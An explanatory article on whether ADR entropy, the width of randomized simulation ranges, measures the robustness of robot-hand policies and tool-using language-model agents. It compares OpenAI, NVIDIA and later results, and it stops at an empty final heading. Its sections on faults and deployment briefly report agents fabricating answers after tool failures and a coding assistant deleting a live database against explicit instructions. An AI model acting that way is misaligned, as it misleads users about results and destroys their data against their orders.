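# Randomization range width as a measure of robustness in trained agents

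## Background: training agents on varied conditions and asking how reliable they are

Automatic domain randomization (ADR) is a method for training an agent, such as the program that controls a robot hand, in simulation. The training software draws the properties of each simulated world at random from ranges, and it widens a range when the agent does well at the range's edge. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), from the AI company OpenAI, introduced the method and summed up the ranges in one number, called ADR entropy. A high value means the agent trained on widely differing worlds. Because ADR widens a range only after the agent has succeeded, it is natural to read the number as a sign of robustness. It could be read the same way for software agents built on language models, whose tools (search services, databases, booking systems) sometimes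 fail. Whether this is a good reading depends a lot on what "robust" means, and people who test agents use the word in several ways.

### Agents, policies and episodes

An agent is a system that repeatedly takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose each action. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to reinforcement learning, notes that writers often use "policy" and "agent" interchangeably, because the policy determines the agent's actions. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network. Reinforcement learning trains the network by trial and error. Software assigns a numerical reward to what happens and adjusts the network so that high-reward behaviour becomes more common. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end.

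For example, *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) trained a policy to turn a block to a target orientation on the palm of a five-fingered robot hand. About twelve times a second, the policy received the positions of the fingertips and the block and output small changes to the joint angles. Reward grew as the block turned towards the target, with a bonus of 5 for reaching it and a penalty of 20 for dropping the block. After each success, the policy received a new target. In the later version by Akkaya and colleagues, a training episode ended when the hand had reached 50 targets in a row, dropped the block, or spent 400 time steps on one target without reaching it.

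The other example is a language model that handles airline bookings. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests such an agent on a small invented airline with 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent's actions are messages to a customer, played by a second language model, and calls to tools, which are software functions that look up flights or change a reservation. The episode ends when the customer has nothing more to ask. It counts as a success if the airline's database then matches the one correct outcome and the agent has told the customer everything they needed to know. (Yao and colleagues use "policy" to mean the airline's written rules on baggage, refunds and so on, not a policy in the reinforcement learning sense.) Unlike the hand, the booking agent did not practice in this world beforehand. Yao and colleagues gave instructions and tools to existing general-purpose language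 models.

### The reality gap, and ranges chosen by hand

Reinforcement learning needs millions of attempts, far more than a physical robot hand can make. A simulator can supply them. Andrychowicz and colleagues used 384 machines to generate about two years of simulated experience every hour. But simulators are wrong in many small ways. Their simulator applied turning force directly to the joints, whereas the real hand pulls on tendons, and it treated touching surfaces as perfectly rigid. A policy can learn to depend on such errors and then fail on the real hand.

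Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, called these differences the reality gap. One remedy is to measure the real machine and tune the simulator to match, but this is slow and still leaves out effects such as wear or slack in the gears. Tobin and colleagues tried domain randomization, which means training in many versions of the simulator with randomly drawn properties. They hoped that, with enough variety in training, the network would handle the real world as one more variation. They trained a network to locate objects in crude computer-drawn scenes with random colours, lights and camera positions. Its average error was about 1.5 cm on real photographs, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images, so a smaller gap remained.

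For the block-turning hand, Andrychowicz and colleagues randomized physics as well as appearance. At the start of each episode, their software drew multipliers for surface friction (between 0.7 and 1.3), masses (0.5 to 1.5) and the object's size (0.95 to 1.05), along with values for other properties. These values stayed fixed until the episode ended, so a policy with memory could infer the block's weight from the first few movements and adjust. Measurement was still needed alongside randomization. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes the usual practice, in which engineers first calibrate the simulator to the real machine so that the random variations around it have a fair chance of including the real conditions.

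Researchers had to choose range limits such as 0.7 and 1.3 by hand. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik’s Cube with a robot hand* (2019), the public announcement of the ADR work, explains that too much randomization makes learning difficult, while too little leaves the policy unprepared for the real robot. The right width can't be calculated in advance because nobody knows the simulator's errors. Researchers therefore chose ranges, trained a policy, tried it on the robot and then changed the ranges. Akkaya and colleagues say that their earlier block-turning work took a significant amount of this manual tuning, and that tuning gets harder and less intuitive with every property added. ADR replaces it with a rule that moves the range limits according to the policy's performance.

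### Faults and their severity

A booking agent faces a reality gap of its own. The tools in *τ-bench* are short Python functions that behave the same way every time. A real reservation service goes down, slows down and changes its data formats. A fault is any such departure from a tool's normal behaviour, and three kinds will do for the present:

- An error code: the agent tries to hold a seat, and the service returns code 429, which means that it has received too many requests.
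- A delay: the flight search takes so long that the connection times out.
- Stale data: the search succeeds, but the fare comes from an old stored copy and is no longer on sale.

In fault injection, testers create faults on purpose. In the procedure *SSCBench* (2026) describes, the tester picks a task and an agent, introduces an error at one of the agent's tool calls, records what the agent does afterward, and scores the result.

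Severity is how strong or how frequent a fault is, on a stated scale. The scale could be seconds for a delay, the age of the copy for stale data, or the number of consecutive calls the service refuses for an error code. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026), a benchmark that includes a travel-booking agent, instead uses the chance that a fault affects any given tool call, from 5–10% at the light setting to 25–30% at the heavy one. With five tool calls and a 20% chance of a fault at each, about two episodes in three contain at least one fault.

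A claim that an agent tolerates faults up to severity 0.3 means very little without the kind of fault and the scale, because severities on different scales can't be compared and the kind of fault can matter more than its strength. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, injected single faults into multi-step tasks with six language models. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so even 58.8% overstates how well they detected wrong values. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, asked agents for the current population of India and replaced the tool's answer with the 2011 census figure. Three of five agent configurations reported the old number as current, although the data included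 the year. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that agents tended to acknowledge failure honestly after outright refusals, but made up answers in up to 38% of cases when they received partial data.

### Four things that people call robustness

*Average success* is the share of episodes that an agent completes under a test's ordinary conditions. Most published scores measure this. For instance, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that the language model Claude Opus 4.1 completed 54.0% of the 50 airline tasks from *τ-bench* with the tools working. A high average indicates skill, but it doesn't measure what happens when a tool breaks.

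*Success under faults* is the share of tasks that an agent completes when something goes wrong. OpenAI meant roughly this when it called its Rubik's cube hand robust, because the hand still managed most of its moves when testers disturbed it in ways that training had never included, such as with a stuffed giraffe. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide success with injected faults by success on the same tasks without them, and cap the result at 1. This ratio separates robustness from skill, so one agent can score higher than another while completing fewer tasks both with and without faults. For example, an agent that falls from 90% to 45% scores 0.5, while one that completes 40% either way scores 1.

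*Consistency* concerns repeated attempts at the same task. Suppose two agents both average 50%, but one completes the same half of the tasks every time, while the other has an even chance on every task on every attempt. A company could use the first agent for the tasks it can do, but could not safely give the second any task. Language-model agents vary between runs even when nothing disturbs them. In Kraishan's experiment, two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The survey *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats consistency as separate from task completion and the handling of tool failures. Consistency is usually measured by pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts succeed.

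*Success in deployment*, which is what a buyer or an operator wants to know about, depends on facts outside the agent. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence gathered under those conditions. The evidence goes out of date when the model or its tools change. For the hand, deployment means running on the physical robot, and for the booking agent it means working with a particular airline's systems, which fail in their own ways. Good test results do not guarantee success in deployment. Rabanser and colleagues cite several agents that looked capable in internal assessments and then failed in use, including Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database against explicit instructions.

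### The function p(s)

The function p(s) connects most of these ideas. It gives the chance that the agent completes an episode under conditions of severity s, where s = 0 means normal conditions. For the booking agent, s could be the chance of a fault at each tool call. For the hand, it could be the distance of the friction multiplier from its calibrated value of 1, so the manually chosen range from 0.7 to 1.3 extends to s = 0.3 in both directions. Because the hand can succeed many times in one episode, p also needs a cut-off, such as ten targets reached before a drop. With several properties or kinds of fault, s becomes a list of numbers, one for each.

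Average success on an ordinary benchmark is then p(0), and success under faults is p(s) at some s above zero. Success in deployment is an average of p(s) over the deployment distribution, the mix of conditions that the agent meets in actual use:

success in use = sum over all severities s of (share of episodes at severity s) × p(s)

A hypothetical agent completes 95% of bookings when there are no faults, 90% when faults are mild and 40% when they are severe. At an airline where 90% of episodes have no faults, 9% have mild ones and 1% have severe ones, it completes 94% of its bookings. At an airline where the shares are 50%, 30% and 20%, it completes 82.5%. The agent's p(s) is the same at both airlines, so predicting its success rate in use requires knowing the local mix of faults as well as p(s).

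Range width, pass^k and severity curves each capture part of p(s). A severity curve plots p(s) at the tested severities. The width of a range that ADR has reached shows roughly how far s can move before performance at the edge drops below a set threshold, but not how high p(s) is inside the range or how fast it falls outside. Because p(s) averages over tasks, it is 50% both for an agent that always completes half the tasks and never completes the rest, and for one that has a 50% chance on every task; pass^k distinguishes the two by repeating trials at a fixed s.

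### Why a wider range has a higher entropy

Entropy measures how unpredictable a random draw is. ADR draws most properties uniformly, so every value between the lowest and the highest is equally likely. The entropy of such a draw is the natural logarithm of the range's width, so a wider range has a higher entropy. The friction range from 0.7 to 1.3 has a width of 0.6, and its logarithm is about −0.51. The mass range from 0.5 to 1.5 has a width of 1, and its logarithm is 0. A negative value only means that the width is less than 1. Doubling the width of any range, narrow or wide, adds about 0.69 to its entropy. ADR entropy is the average of these logarithms over all the randomized properties.

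The entropy formula doesn't include a success rate. OpenAI's announcement calls entropy a measure of the complexity of the environment, so it describes the training worlds. It is connected to the agent only by the rule that widens a range after the agent performs well at its edge, and that performance is in simulation, on properties the researchers thought to vary. Does the width of the ranges an agent has mastered predict how reliable it is in use?

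## How ADR widens the ranges and turns them into one number

How much a wide range shows about a policy depends on the rule that widens it and the formula that combines the widths into one number.

### The widening rule

Akkaya and colleagues start from a single simulated environment, with settings that they calibrated on the physical hand. Each property that the software can vary has an environment parameter, which they write as λ, and each λ has a lower and an upper bound. At first both bounds equal the calibrated value, so every range has zero width. ADR then repeats these steps:

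1. Pick one parameter at random, and toss a coin to choose its lower or its upper bound.
2. Set the parameter exactly to that bound, and draw all the other parameters uniformly from their current ranges.
3. Run the policy for one episode and count its successes, up to the cap of 50 targets.
4. Add the count to a list that belongs to that bound.
5. Once the list holds 240 counts, average them and empty the list. If the average is 20 or more, move the bound outwards by 0.02. If it is 10 or less, move the bound inwards by 0.02. In between, leave it where it is.

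Suppose the upper bound for cube size is λ = 0.40, and the policy averages 23 successes over 240 episodes there. ADR raises the bound to 0.42. If the next 240 episodes average 17, the bound stays at 0.42 until the policy improves enough to average 20. The average can also fall while the bound does not change, because the other ranges have widened and the policy must now handle large cubes with more unusual friction and longer delays.

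About half of all episodes follow these steps. In the other half, the software draws every parameter at random, purely to produce training data. Akkaya and colleagues train the policy on both halves because discarding the edge episodes would waste a lot of simulation. The policy therefore trains on extreme values more often than it would with uniform draws from the ranges.

ADR widens ranges slowly. Reaching a width of 1 takes 50 outward moves, and each move takes 240 episodes, so one parameter needs at least 12,000 episodes at its bounds.

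Akkaya and colleagues compared ADR with training on fixed ranges from the start. They took four sets of ranges that ADR had reached on the block-turning task and trained a new policy from scratch on each. All four policies improved more slowly than one training under ADR, and wider fixed ranges meant slower learning. The experiment also shows that wide ranges don't necessarily indicate skill. A policy trained on fixed wide ranges has high entropy from its first episode, when it can't yet turn a block at all.

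### From ranges to nats per dimension

Written out for d parameters, all drawn independently and uniformly, the average of the logarithms is

ADR entropy = (1/d) × Σ log(upper bound − lower bound)

where the sum runs over the d parameters and the logarithm is natural. The unit is nats per dimension (npd). One can picture the ranges as the sides of a box in d dimensions. The sum of the logarithms is then the logarithm of the box's volume, and dividing by d gives the average side on a logarithmic scale.

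The exponential function turns an entropy back into a width. For −0.348 npd it gives 0.71, and for 0.393 npd it gives 1.48. This "typical width" is the geometric mean of the ranges, or the width they would all have if they were equal and the entropy stayed the same. These are the values that Akkaya and colleagues report for their control policies, with the conversion added:

| Task | Policy | ADR entropy (npd) | Typical width |
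|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Hand-tuned ranges | −0.348* | 0.71 |
| Block | ADR (Small), after 0.64 days | −0.881 | 0.41 |
| Block | ADR (Medium), after 4.37 days | −0.135 | 0.87 |
| Block | ADR (Large), after 13.76 days | 0.126 | 1.13 |
| Block | ADR (XL) | 0.305 | 1.36 |
| Block | ADR (XXL) | 0.393 | 1.48 |
| Rubik's cube | Hand-tuned ranges | −0.569* | 0.57 |
| Rubik's cube | ADR, after about two weeks | −0.084 | 0.92 |
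| Rubik's cube | ADR (XL) | 0.467 | 1.60 |
| Rubik's cube | ADR (XXL) | 0.479 | 1.61 |

(The asterisks mark values that come from a different procedure, which the discussion of tolerated width below explains.)

The entropy can be negative, unlike that of a coin or die. Each face of a die has a probability, which cannot exceed 1, so the entropy is never below zero. A continuous draw has a density instead, which can exceed 1 and make the entropy negative. On a range of width 0.5, for example, the density is 2. The entropy also has no lower bound. All the widths are zero when training starts, and the formula gives minus infinity until every range has opened.

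The average also doesn't show how the widths are distributed. Two ranges of widths 0.25 and 4 give 0 npd, and so do two ranges of width 1. Widening a range by 0.02 adds 0.18 to the logarithm of its width if it was 0.10 wide, but only 0.01 if it was 2.00 wide. A rise in ADR entropy may therefore come mostly from a few narrow ranges.

### The same ranges on different scales

The parameter λ is usually not a physical quantity. For the size of the cube, the software computes

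x = x₀ · exp(0.15λ)

where x₀ is the default size and x is the size in the simulated world. By the end of training, the Rubik's cube in the simulator ranged from 0.049 to 0.066 metres across. To find the width in λ, take the logarithm of 0.066/0.049 and divide by 0.15. The result is about 1.99, and its logarithm is 0.69. In metres, however, the width is 0.017, and the logarithm of that is −4.07. In millimetres the width is 17, which gives 2.83. These three numbers describe the same cubes.

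The effect persists with more parameters. Akkaya and colleagues list three more final ranges for the Rubik's cube task: 0.05 to 0.13 seconds for the simulator's time step, 6 to 14 metres per second squared for gravity, and 0.036 to 0.158 kilograms for the cube's mass. Applied to all four ranges in metres, seconds and kilograms, the formula gives −1.66 npd. With sizes in millimetres, time steps in milliseconds, masses in grams and gravity unchanged, it gives 3.52 npd. Changing the units moves the result by more than 5 nats, whereas the entropies in the table above differ by at most 1.4 nats.

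Akkaya and colleagues compute entropy in λ, which has no units, but the weight of 0.15 in the formula sets the scale as a unit would. With a weight of 0.30, the same cubes would have needed a λ range half as wide, and cube size would have contributed 0.69 nats less. The weights also differ between parameters: 0.15 for cube size, 0.6 for the time step, 1 for sliding friction and 2 for the cube's rolling friction. A λ range of width 1 counts as 0 nats for each parameter, but it makes the largest cube 16% bigger than the smallest and the highest rolling friction more than seven times the lowest. The weights also affect how fast ADR changes the ranges, because a step of 0.02 in λ changes the cube's size by 0.3% and its rolling friction by 4%.

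Some parameters correspond even less directly to a physical range. For tendon stiffness, the software draws a random multiplier from a bell curve. One λ sets the curve's centre, and the absolute value of another sets its spread. If ADR widened the second λ's range from [0, 1] to [−1, 1], the policy would train on the same spreads as before, but the range would contribute 0.69 nats more.

Dividing by d keeps the result from doubling when researchers randomize twice as many properties over equally wide ranges. Akkaya and colleagues say the division makes it possible to compare different environment parameterizations. This is only partly right, because the result still depends on the choice of scale, as the cube shows, and on which properties are included in the average.

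Suppose the block-turning simulator has 30 parameters and a researcher adds five that don't affect the task, such as the colour of the laboratory walls, which the policy can't see because it receives positions and angles rather than images. The policy scores just as well at the edge of a wall-colour range as anywhere else, so as long as it averages 20 successes overall, ADR will keep widening that range until it hits a limit. Akkaya and colleagues limit bounds to 4.0. If this applies in both directions, the widest possible range is 8, which contributes 2.08 nats. Five such parameters would raise ADR (Large) from 0.126 to about 0.41 npd, above ADR (XXL), without improving the policy.

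For example, in the same work, Akkaya and colleagues also used ADR to train the vision networks that locate the block from camera images. The parameters there included lighting and image noise, and the entropy reached 1.420 npd. This doesn't mean that the vision networks were far more robust than the policy that turned the block.

Entropies can be compared when the parameters and their scales stay the same. Switching from metres to millimetres adds the same constant to both entropies, so the difference between them doesn't change. ADR (Small), ADR (Medium) and ADR (Large) are snapshots of one training run, and the typical width grew by a factor of 2.7 from the first to the last. Comparisons are less reliable for the best policies, because Akkaya and colleagues trained those for months while changing the network, the simulated environment and the training settings. Their entropies may not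 cover quite the same parameters.

### Training width and tolerated width

The two hand-tuned policies in the table needed a different procedure because researchers, not ADR, chose their training ranges. Akkaya and colleagues froze each trained policy and ran ADR on it until the ranges settled. The entropy of those ranges, marked with an asterisk, is the policy's tolerated width. The values for the other policies are training widths, which measure the ranges each policy was training on when the researchers saved it.

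Training width can lag behind ability because ADR moves a bound by only 0.02 for every 240 episodes, however fast the policy improves. It can also overstate ability, because a policy may push a bound outwards with an average of 20 and later slip to 11 at that same bound, and ADR will not pull the bound back until the average reaches 10.

Tolerated width is also ambiguous, because the same frozen policy can get a smaller or larger width depending on where ADR starts. ADR leaves a bound in place while the policy's average performance there is between 10 and 20. If it starts from narrow ranges, it moves the bound outwards until the average drops below 20. If it starts from very wide ranges, it moves the bound inwards only until the average rises above 10, which can leave a wider range.

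The −0.348 for the hand-tuned block policy is therefore a tolerated width, while the 0.126 for ADR (Large) is a training width. Akkaya and colleagues call the hand-tuned value an upper bound, presumably because this policy averaged 42.5 successes out of 50 in simulated conditions like those it trained on, so ADR would have widened its ranges at least as far as those conditions. If so, the comparison is fair evidence that ADR (Large) trained on more varied worlds. It is less useful for comparing what the two finished policies can cope with. That would require freezing ADR (Large) too and running the same procedure on it, but Akkaya and colleagues give tolerated widths only for the hand-tuned policies.

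Tolerated width is the more natural candidate of the two for measuring robustness, because it describes the finished agent, whether or not that agent trained under ADR. One could measure it for a booking agent built on an off-the-shelf language model, which has no training width.

### What OpenAI claimed for the number

Akkaya and colleagues introduce ADR entropy "to quantify the amount of ADR expansion", meaning how far the ranges have widened, and never define it as a measure of robustness. Their public announcement likewise ties it to the environment's complexity. They tested robustness separately, by disturbing the real hand, and did not relate the results to entropy.

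The evidence for treating ADR entropy as a measure of robustness is a correlation. Policies trained with higher entropy tended to do better on the physical hand, and Akkaya and colleagues even write that transfer to the real robot "clearly depends on the entropy per dimension".

"Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand" also offers a reason to expect wider ranges to help on a real robot. A network of limited size can't memorize a separate solution for every environment if there are enough of them, so wide ranges may push it to infer the conditions as it goes, which would help on a real robot too. To test this, a small second network was trained to predict from the policy's memory, 4.8 simulated seconds into an episode, whether the block was larger or smaller than average. Predictions were right 68% of the time for ADR (Small) and 83% for ADR (XL). These results fit the explanation, but the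 test covered only four policies and one property of the block.

### NVIDIA's version

NVIDIA later applied ADR to a cheaper, four-fingered hand, again to turn a cube to target orientations. In *DeXtreme*, Handa, Allshire and colleagues (2022) ran 16,384 simulated hands at once on each of eight graphics processors and set aside 40% of them for tests at the bounds. A bound moves outwards when the average there exceeds 20 successes and inwards when it falls below 5. Between those thresholds it stays where it is, and this band is wider than OpenAI's. The average covers the latest 256 episodes at that bound, and the software discards them only when the bound moves, because they then describe the old setting.

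Handa and colleagues started each parameter with a range, taken from calibration or a best guess, rather than starting from a single environment. For some parameters, they also set limits that ADR could not pass. The range for the object's friction multiplier widened from 0.3–0.9 to 0.01–1.60, and the range for the chance of a delayed action widened from 0–0.05 to 0–0.31. Masses and sizes stayed within fixed ranges because the simulator could not vary them freely during a run.

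The main change Handa and colleagues made was to give every parameter its own step size. OpenAI used a single step of 0.02 and a formula such as x₀ · exp(0.15λ) to convert λ into a physical value, while Handa and colleagues could mostly work with the physical quantity directly. They say that this made training more stable but required more tuning. The entropy still depends on the choice of units. Their cube position updates arrive every 1 to 6 control steps, a range that contributes 1.61 nats. Measured in seconds, at 30 control steps per second, the same range would contribute −1.79 nats. The probability of a delay can't exceed 1, so its range can never contribute more than 0 nats, however well the policy copes with delays.

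Handa and colleagues' best policies reached about −0.2 npd, slightly below OpenAI's ADR (Medium). The parameters, scales and robot all differ, so we can't tell from these figures which policy had more varied training. Handa and colleagues call the entropy a "rough proxy" for the amount of randomization because the dimensions aren't adjusted for difficulty, and they leave its relation to real-world performance for future work.

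The ranges ADR reaches can depend on the order in which they widen, because it tests one bound at a time and keeps no record of which combinations of values are hard. If the friction range happens to widen first, every later test of motor delay takes place amid unusual friction, and the delay range may get stuck early. The reverse may happen if delay widens first, so two runs could finish with similar entropies and quite different strengths. Handa and colleagues report this problem from practical experience, without a controlled experiment, but it follows directly from how the algorithm works. It contradicts their claim that ADR will discover the maximum ranges over which a policy can perform. They ran ADR separately on each of the eight processors partly so that the policy would train on several different sets of extremes.

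### Entropy as the training objective

In OpenAI's algorithm the entropy is a by-product that researchers read off afterwards. Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, make it the goal:

maximize the entropy of the training distribution, subject to success rate ≥ α

Each episode either succeeds or fails, and α is the share of episodes that must succeed. The method, DORAEMON, alternates between training the policy and reshaping the distribution. It gives each parameter a Beta distribution, a flexible curve on a bounded interval, instead of a flat range, and limits how far these curves can shift in one update. It estimates how the policy would do under a new distribution by reweighting the results of ordinary training episodes, so it doesn't have to run episodes at the edges of the range. If success falls below α, the method first looks for a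 nearby distribution on which the policy succeeds more often.

Tiboni and colleagues designed their method partly in response to ADR, which they criticize for spending half its training time at the bounds and for updating at most one bound with each result. They also rescale every parameter to run from 0 to 1 during optimization. This removes the effect of units, such as metres or millimetres, but the result then depends on which interval the researchers mapped to 0 to 1.

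The success constraint in Tiboni and colleagues' method applies to the average over the whole distribution, while ADR checks each bound separately. They set α to 0.5, so up to half of the training episodes may fail even when entropy is high. Stricter values kept the distribution narrower, and in simulated tests the resulting policies succeeded in a smaller share of the full set of conditions. Entropy can also decrease as training continues. For a simulated walking robot, total entropy over 13 parameters fell from 9.93 after 5 million time steps to 8.46 after 15 million, because the method had narrowed the distribution again to keep the success rate at one half.

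## Did wider ranges predict success on real robot hands?

Akkaya and colleagues gave each block-turning policy ten trials on the physical hand. They counted the targets it reached before it dropped the block, ran out of time or got to 50. They also gave each policy 500 trials in simulation, always under the hand-tuned ranges, even if the policy had trained under ADR. These are the results, from the lowest entropy to the highest:

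| Policy | ADR entropy (npd) | Mean successes, simulation | Mean successes, real hand | Median, real hand | Seconds per success, real hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR (Small) | −0.881 | 21.0 | 1.4 ± 0.9 | 0.5 | 67.49 |
| Hand-tuned ranges | −0.348* | 42.5 | 2.7 ± 1.1 | 1.0 | 31.65 |
| ADR (Medium) | −0.135 | 34.4 | 3.2 ± 1.2 | 2.0 | 29.50 |
| ADR (Large) | 0.126 | 40.5 | 13.3 ± 3.6 | 11.5 | 4.45 |
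| ADR (XL) | 0.305 | 45.0 | 16.0 ± 4.0 | 12.5 | 5.10 |
| ADR (XXL) | 0.393 | 46.7 | 32.0 ± 6.4 | 42.0 | 5.18 |

(The ± values are standard errors, which show roughly how far a mean might move if someone repeated the trials. The asterisk again marks a tolerated width.)

The mean and median number of targets reached on the real hand both rise with entropy at every step, but ten trials per policy are too few to confirm each step. The three narrowest policies all average between 1 and 4 targets, and the gaps between them are about what chance would produce, as is the gap between ADR (Large) and ADR (XL). The trials do separate the three policies that barely work from the two that typically reach about a dozen targets, and those two from ADR (XXL). The six policies reached at least ten targets in 0, 1, 1, 6, 6 and 8 of their ten trials.

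Successes also didn't grow in proportion to width. From ADR (Small) to ADR (Medium), the typical width doubled, but the mean number of successes rose by only 1.8. From ADR (Medium) to ADR (Large), the typical width grew by 30%, the mean number of successes roughly quadrupled, and the time per target fell from about 30 seconds to under 5. Nobody could have predicted a new policy's success count from its entropy, even on this one robot.

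### When the simulated score picked the wrong policy

The best evidence that wider ranges predict success on the robot is the comparison between the hand-tuned policy and ADR (Large). The hand-tuned policy did slightly better in simulation, with 42.5 successes to 40.5, but on the robot it had only 2.7 successes to ADR (Large)'s 13.3. Choosing between the two by entropy rather than simulated score would therefore have identified the better policy for the robot.

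It is also the fairest comparison in the table, because only the simulated environments differed. Both policies trained for just under 14 days with the same network, settings and amount of computing power.

There are two reasons not to read too much into this result. First, the simulated test used the hand-tuned policy's own training conditions, which favored that policy. A simulated test under wider conditions might also have identified the best policy. Second, the simulated score ranks the five ADR policies in exactly the same order as entropy does, so anything entropy adds to a simulated score in this experiment comes from one policy.

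### The Rubik's cube and the vision networks

In the Rubik's cube trials, the hand started with a solved cube and tried to scramble it, which is about as hard as solving it and easier to set up. Every trial used the same sequence of moves, which required 43 successes: 26 turns of a face and 17 flips of the whole cube. A trial ended early if the hand dropped the cube or spent 128 seconds on one move. A vision network always supplied the cube's position. The face angles came from either that network or sensors inside a modified cube.

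| Policy | Face angles from | ADR entropy (npd) | Mean successes | Trials reaching half the scramble | Trials completing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned ranges | Sensors | −0.569* | 1.8 ± 0.4 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| ADR | Sensors | −0.084 | 3.8 ± 1.0 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| ADR (XL) | Sensors | 0.467 | 17.8 ± 4.2 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| ADR (XXL) | Sensors | 0.479 | 26.8 ± 4.9 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
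| ADR (XXL) | Vision | 0.479 | 12.8 ± 3.4 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

With the sensor cube, ranking the policies by entropy again gives the same order as ranking them by performance on the robot. The first two policies were each trained for two weeks, so they can be compared directly. ADR raised the mean from 1.8 to 3.8, but neither policy ever got halfway through the scramble. Akkaya and colleagues give no simulated scores for these policies, so we can't tell from the Rubik's cube results whether entropy predicted performance on the robot better than simulated scores did.

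The vision networks offer a sharper contrast between simulated and real results. The errors below are in degrees, for the orientation of the Rubik's cube and for the angle of its top face:

| Vision network | ADR entropy (npd) | Training hours | Orientation, simulated | Orientation, real | Top face, simulated | Top face, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned ranges | not given | 76.3 | 6.52 | 7.81 | 11.95 | 15.92 |
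| ADR (Small) | −0.565 | 20.9 | 5.02 | 8.93 | 9.34 | 16.57 |
| ADR (Middle) | 0.511 | 30.6 | 15.68 | 8.44 | 20.29 | 15.81 |
| ADR (Large) | 0.806 | 75.1 | 15.76 | 7.48 | 20.78 | 13.83 |

As ADR widened the ranges, errors on simulated images rose sharply and errors on real images fell slightly. An engineer who went by the simulated errors would have chosen ADR (Small), which was the worst of the four on real images. Another network, trained with no randomization, had an orientation error of only 3.95 degrees on simulated images but 128.83 degrees on real ones, too large to be useful.

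The simulated errors rose because the simulated images got harder. Each wider set of ranges produced stranger lighting and colours, so the ADR networks were not all tested on the same simulated images. The networks with wider ranges had also trained for longer. The hand-tuned network had trained for about as long as ADR (Large), and was only 0.33 degrees worse than it on real orientation and about 2 degrees worse on the top face. It beat ADR (Small) on both. Some randomization was essential for the vision networks, but ADR's wider ranges were only modestly better than a decent hand-tuned range.

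### Similar ranges with very different results

The Rubik's cube policies ADR (XL) and ADR (XXL) have entropies of 0.467 and 0.479, which correspond to typical widths of 1.60 and 1.61. The difference is about one outward step of 0.02 per parameter. The policies averaged 17.8 and 26.8 successes, with standard errors of 4.2 and 4.9, so the gap may be partly due to chance. If the gap is real, something other than width produced it, because ranges 1% wider can hardly account for 50% more successes.

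The last row of the Rubik's cube results is harder to attribute to chance. ADR (XXL) fell from 26.8 successes to 12.8 when the face angles came from vision instead of the sensors, even though training had included random noise in the policy's observations. The policy and its entropy were the same in both cases. The sensors were off by about 6 degrees on average, while even the best vision network was off by about 14 degrees on the top face.

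The block-turning policy that Andrychowicz and colleagues built in 2018 averaged 18.8 successes when it was new, but 4.0 when Akkaya and colleagues ran the identical policy again in 2019. They attributed the drop to changes in the hand, which now had more rubber on its fingertips, cables routed inside the fingers, a larger pulley at the wrist and better tendon tensioners. Most of these changes made the hand more durable, but they also made it different from the one the policy was built for.

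The hand-tuned policy in the 2019 block experiment trained on the same ranges as the 2018 policy, and OpenAI had not retuned them for the altered hand. Policies trained on those ranges averaged 18.8 successes on the hand the ranges were tuned for and 2.7 on the altered hand a year later. The 18.8 average is also higher than those of ADR (Large) and ADR (XL), whose ranges were much wider. A comparison table by Handa and colleagues lists an even better hand-tuned policy from 2018, which averaged 26.4 successes with the wrist locked. Narrow ranges evidently worked well when engineers had tuned them to the right values for the hand. Wide ranges seem useful mainly when nobody knows those values or when they change.

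A smaller experiment from 2019 also suggests that placement matters. Akkaya and colleagues trained one policy in their old simulator and another in a simulator recalibrated against the real hand, with a better model of how the finger joints move together. On a simplified Rubik's cube, the policy from the old simulator averaged 4.8 face rotations and the policy from the recalibrated one averaged 14.3. The difference is about as large as the gap between ADR (Medium) and ADR (Large) on the block, and it came from making the simulator more accurate. Each policy again had only ten trials, so the averages are very uncertain.

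### What else changed as the ranges widened

Even where entropy and real success rise together, longer training may be the cause rather than wider ranges. ADR (Small), ADR (Medium) and ADR (Large) are snapshots of one training run, so the policies with higher entropy had also trained longer, and one would expect a policy to improve with 20 times as much practice. Akkaya and colleagues ran this training only once, so we don't know how much a second run with the same settings would have differed.

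The differences are larger for ADR (XL) and ADR (XXL). These policies trained for months, with changes along the way, and had four times the computing power. When the researchers changed the network, they trained the new one to copy the old one's behaviour so training could continue. The Rubik's cube policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience this way. Any of these differences could have raised both the entropy and the success count.

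ADR's widening rule also makes range width correlate with skill. To isolate the effect of width, a researcher would have to train a policy at each of several fixed widths for the same length of time, then test them all on the robot.

Akkaya and colleagues did the first two of these in the experiment described earlier, where policies trained on fixed ranges learned more slowly than those trained with ADR. But they tested the fixed-range policies only in simulation, on the hand-tuned ranges. They suspect that if the task were hard enough and the ranges wide enough, a policy starting from scratch would never succeed often enough to learn.

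This result supports ADR as a training method, since gradually increasing the difficulty clearly helped. It is weaker evidence for width as a measure of robustness, because policies with wider ranges did worse on the simulated test for much of the experiment, given the same amount of training. The result doesn't show whether they would have done better on the real hand, which is the more important question.

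### Signs that the policies adapt

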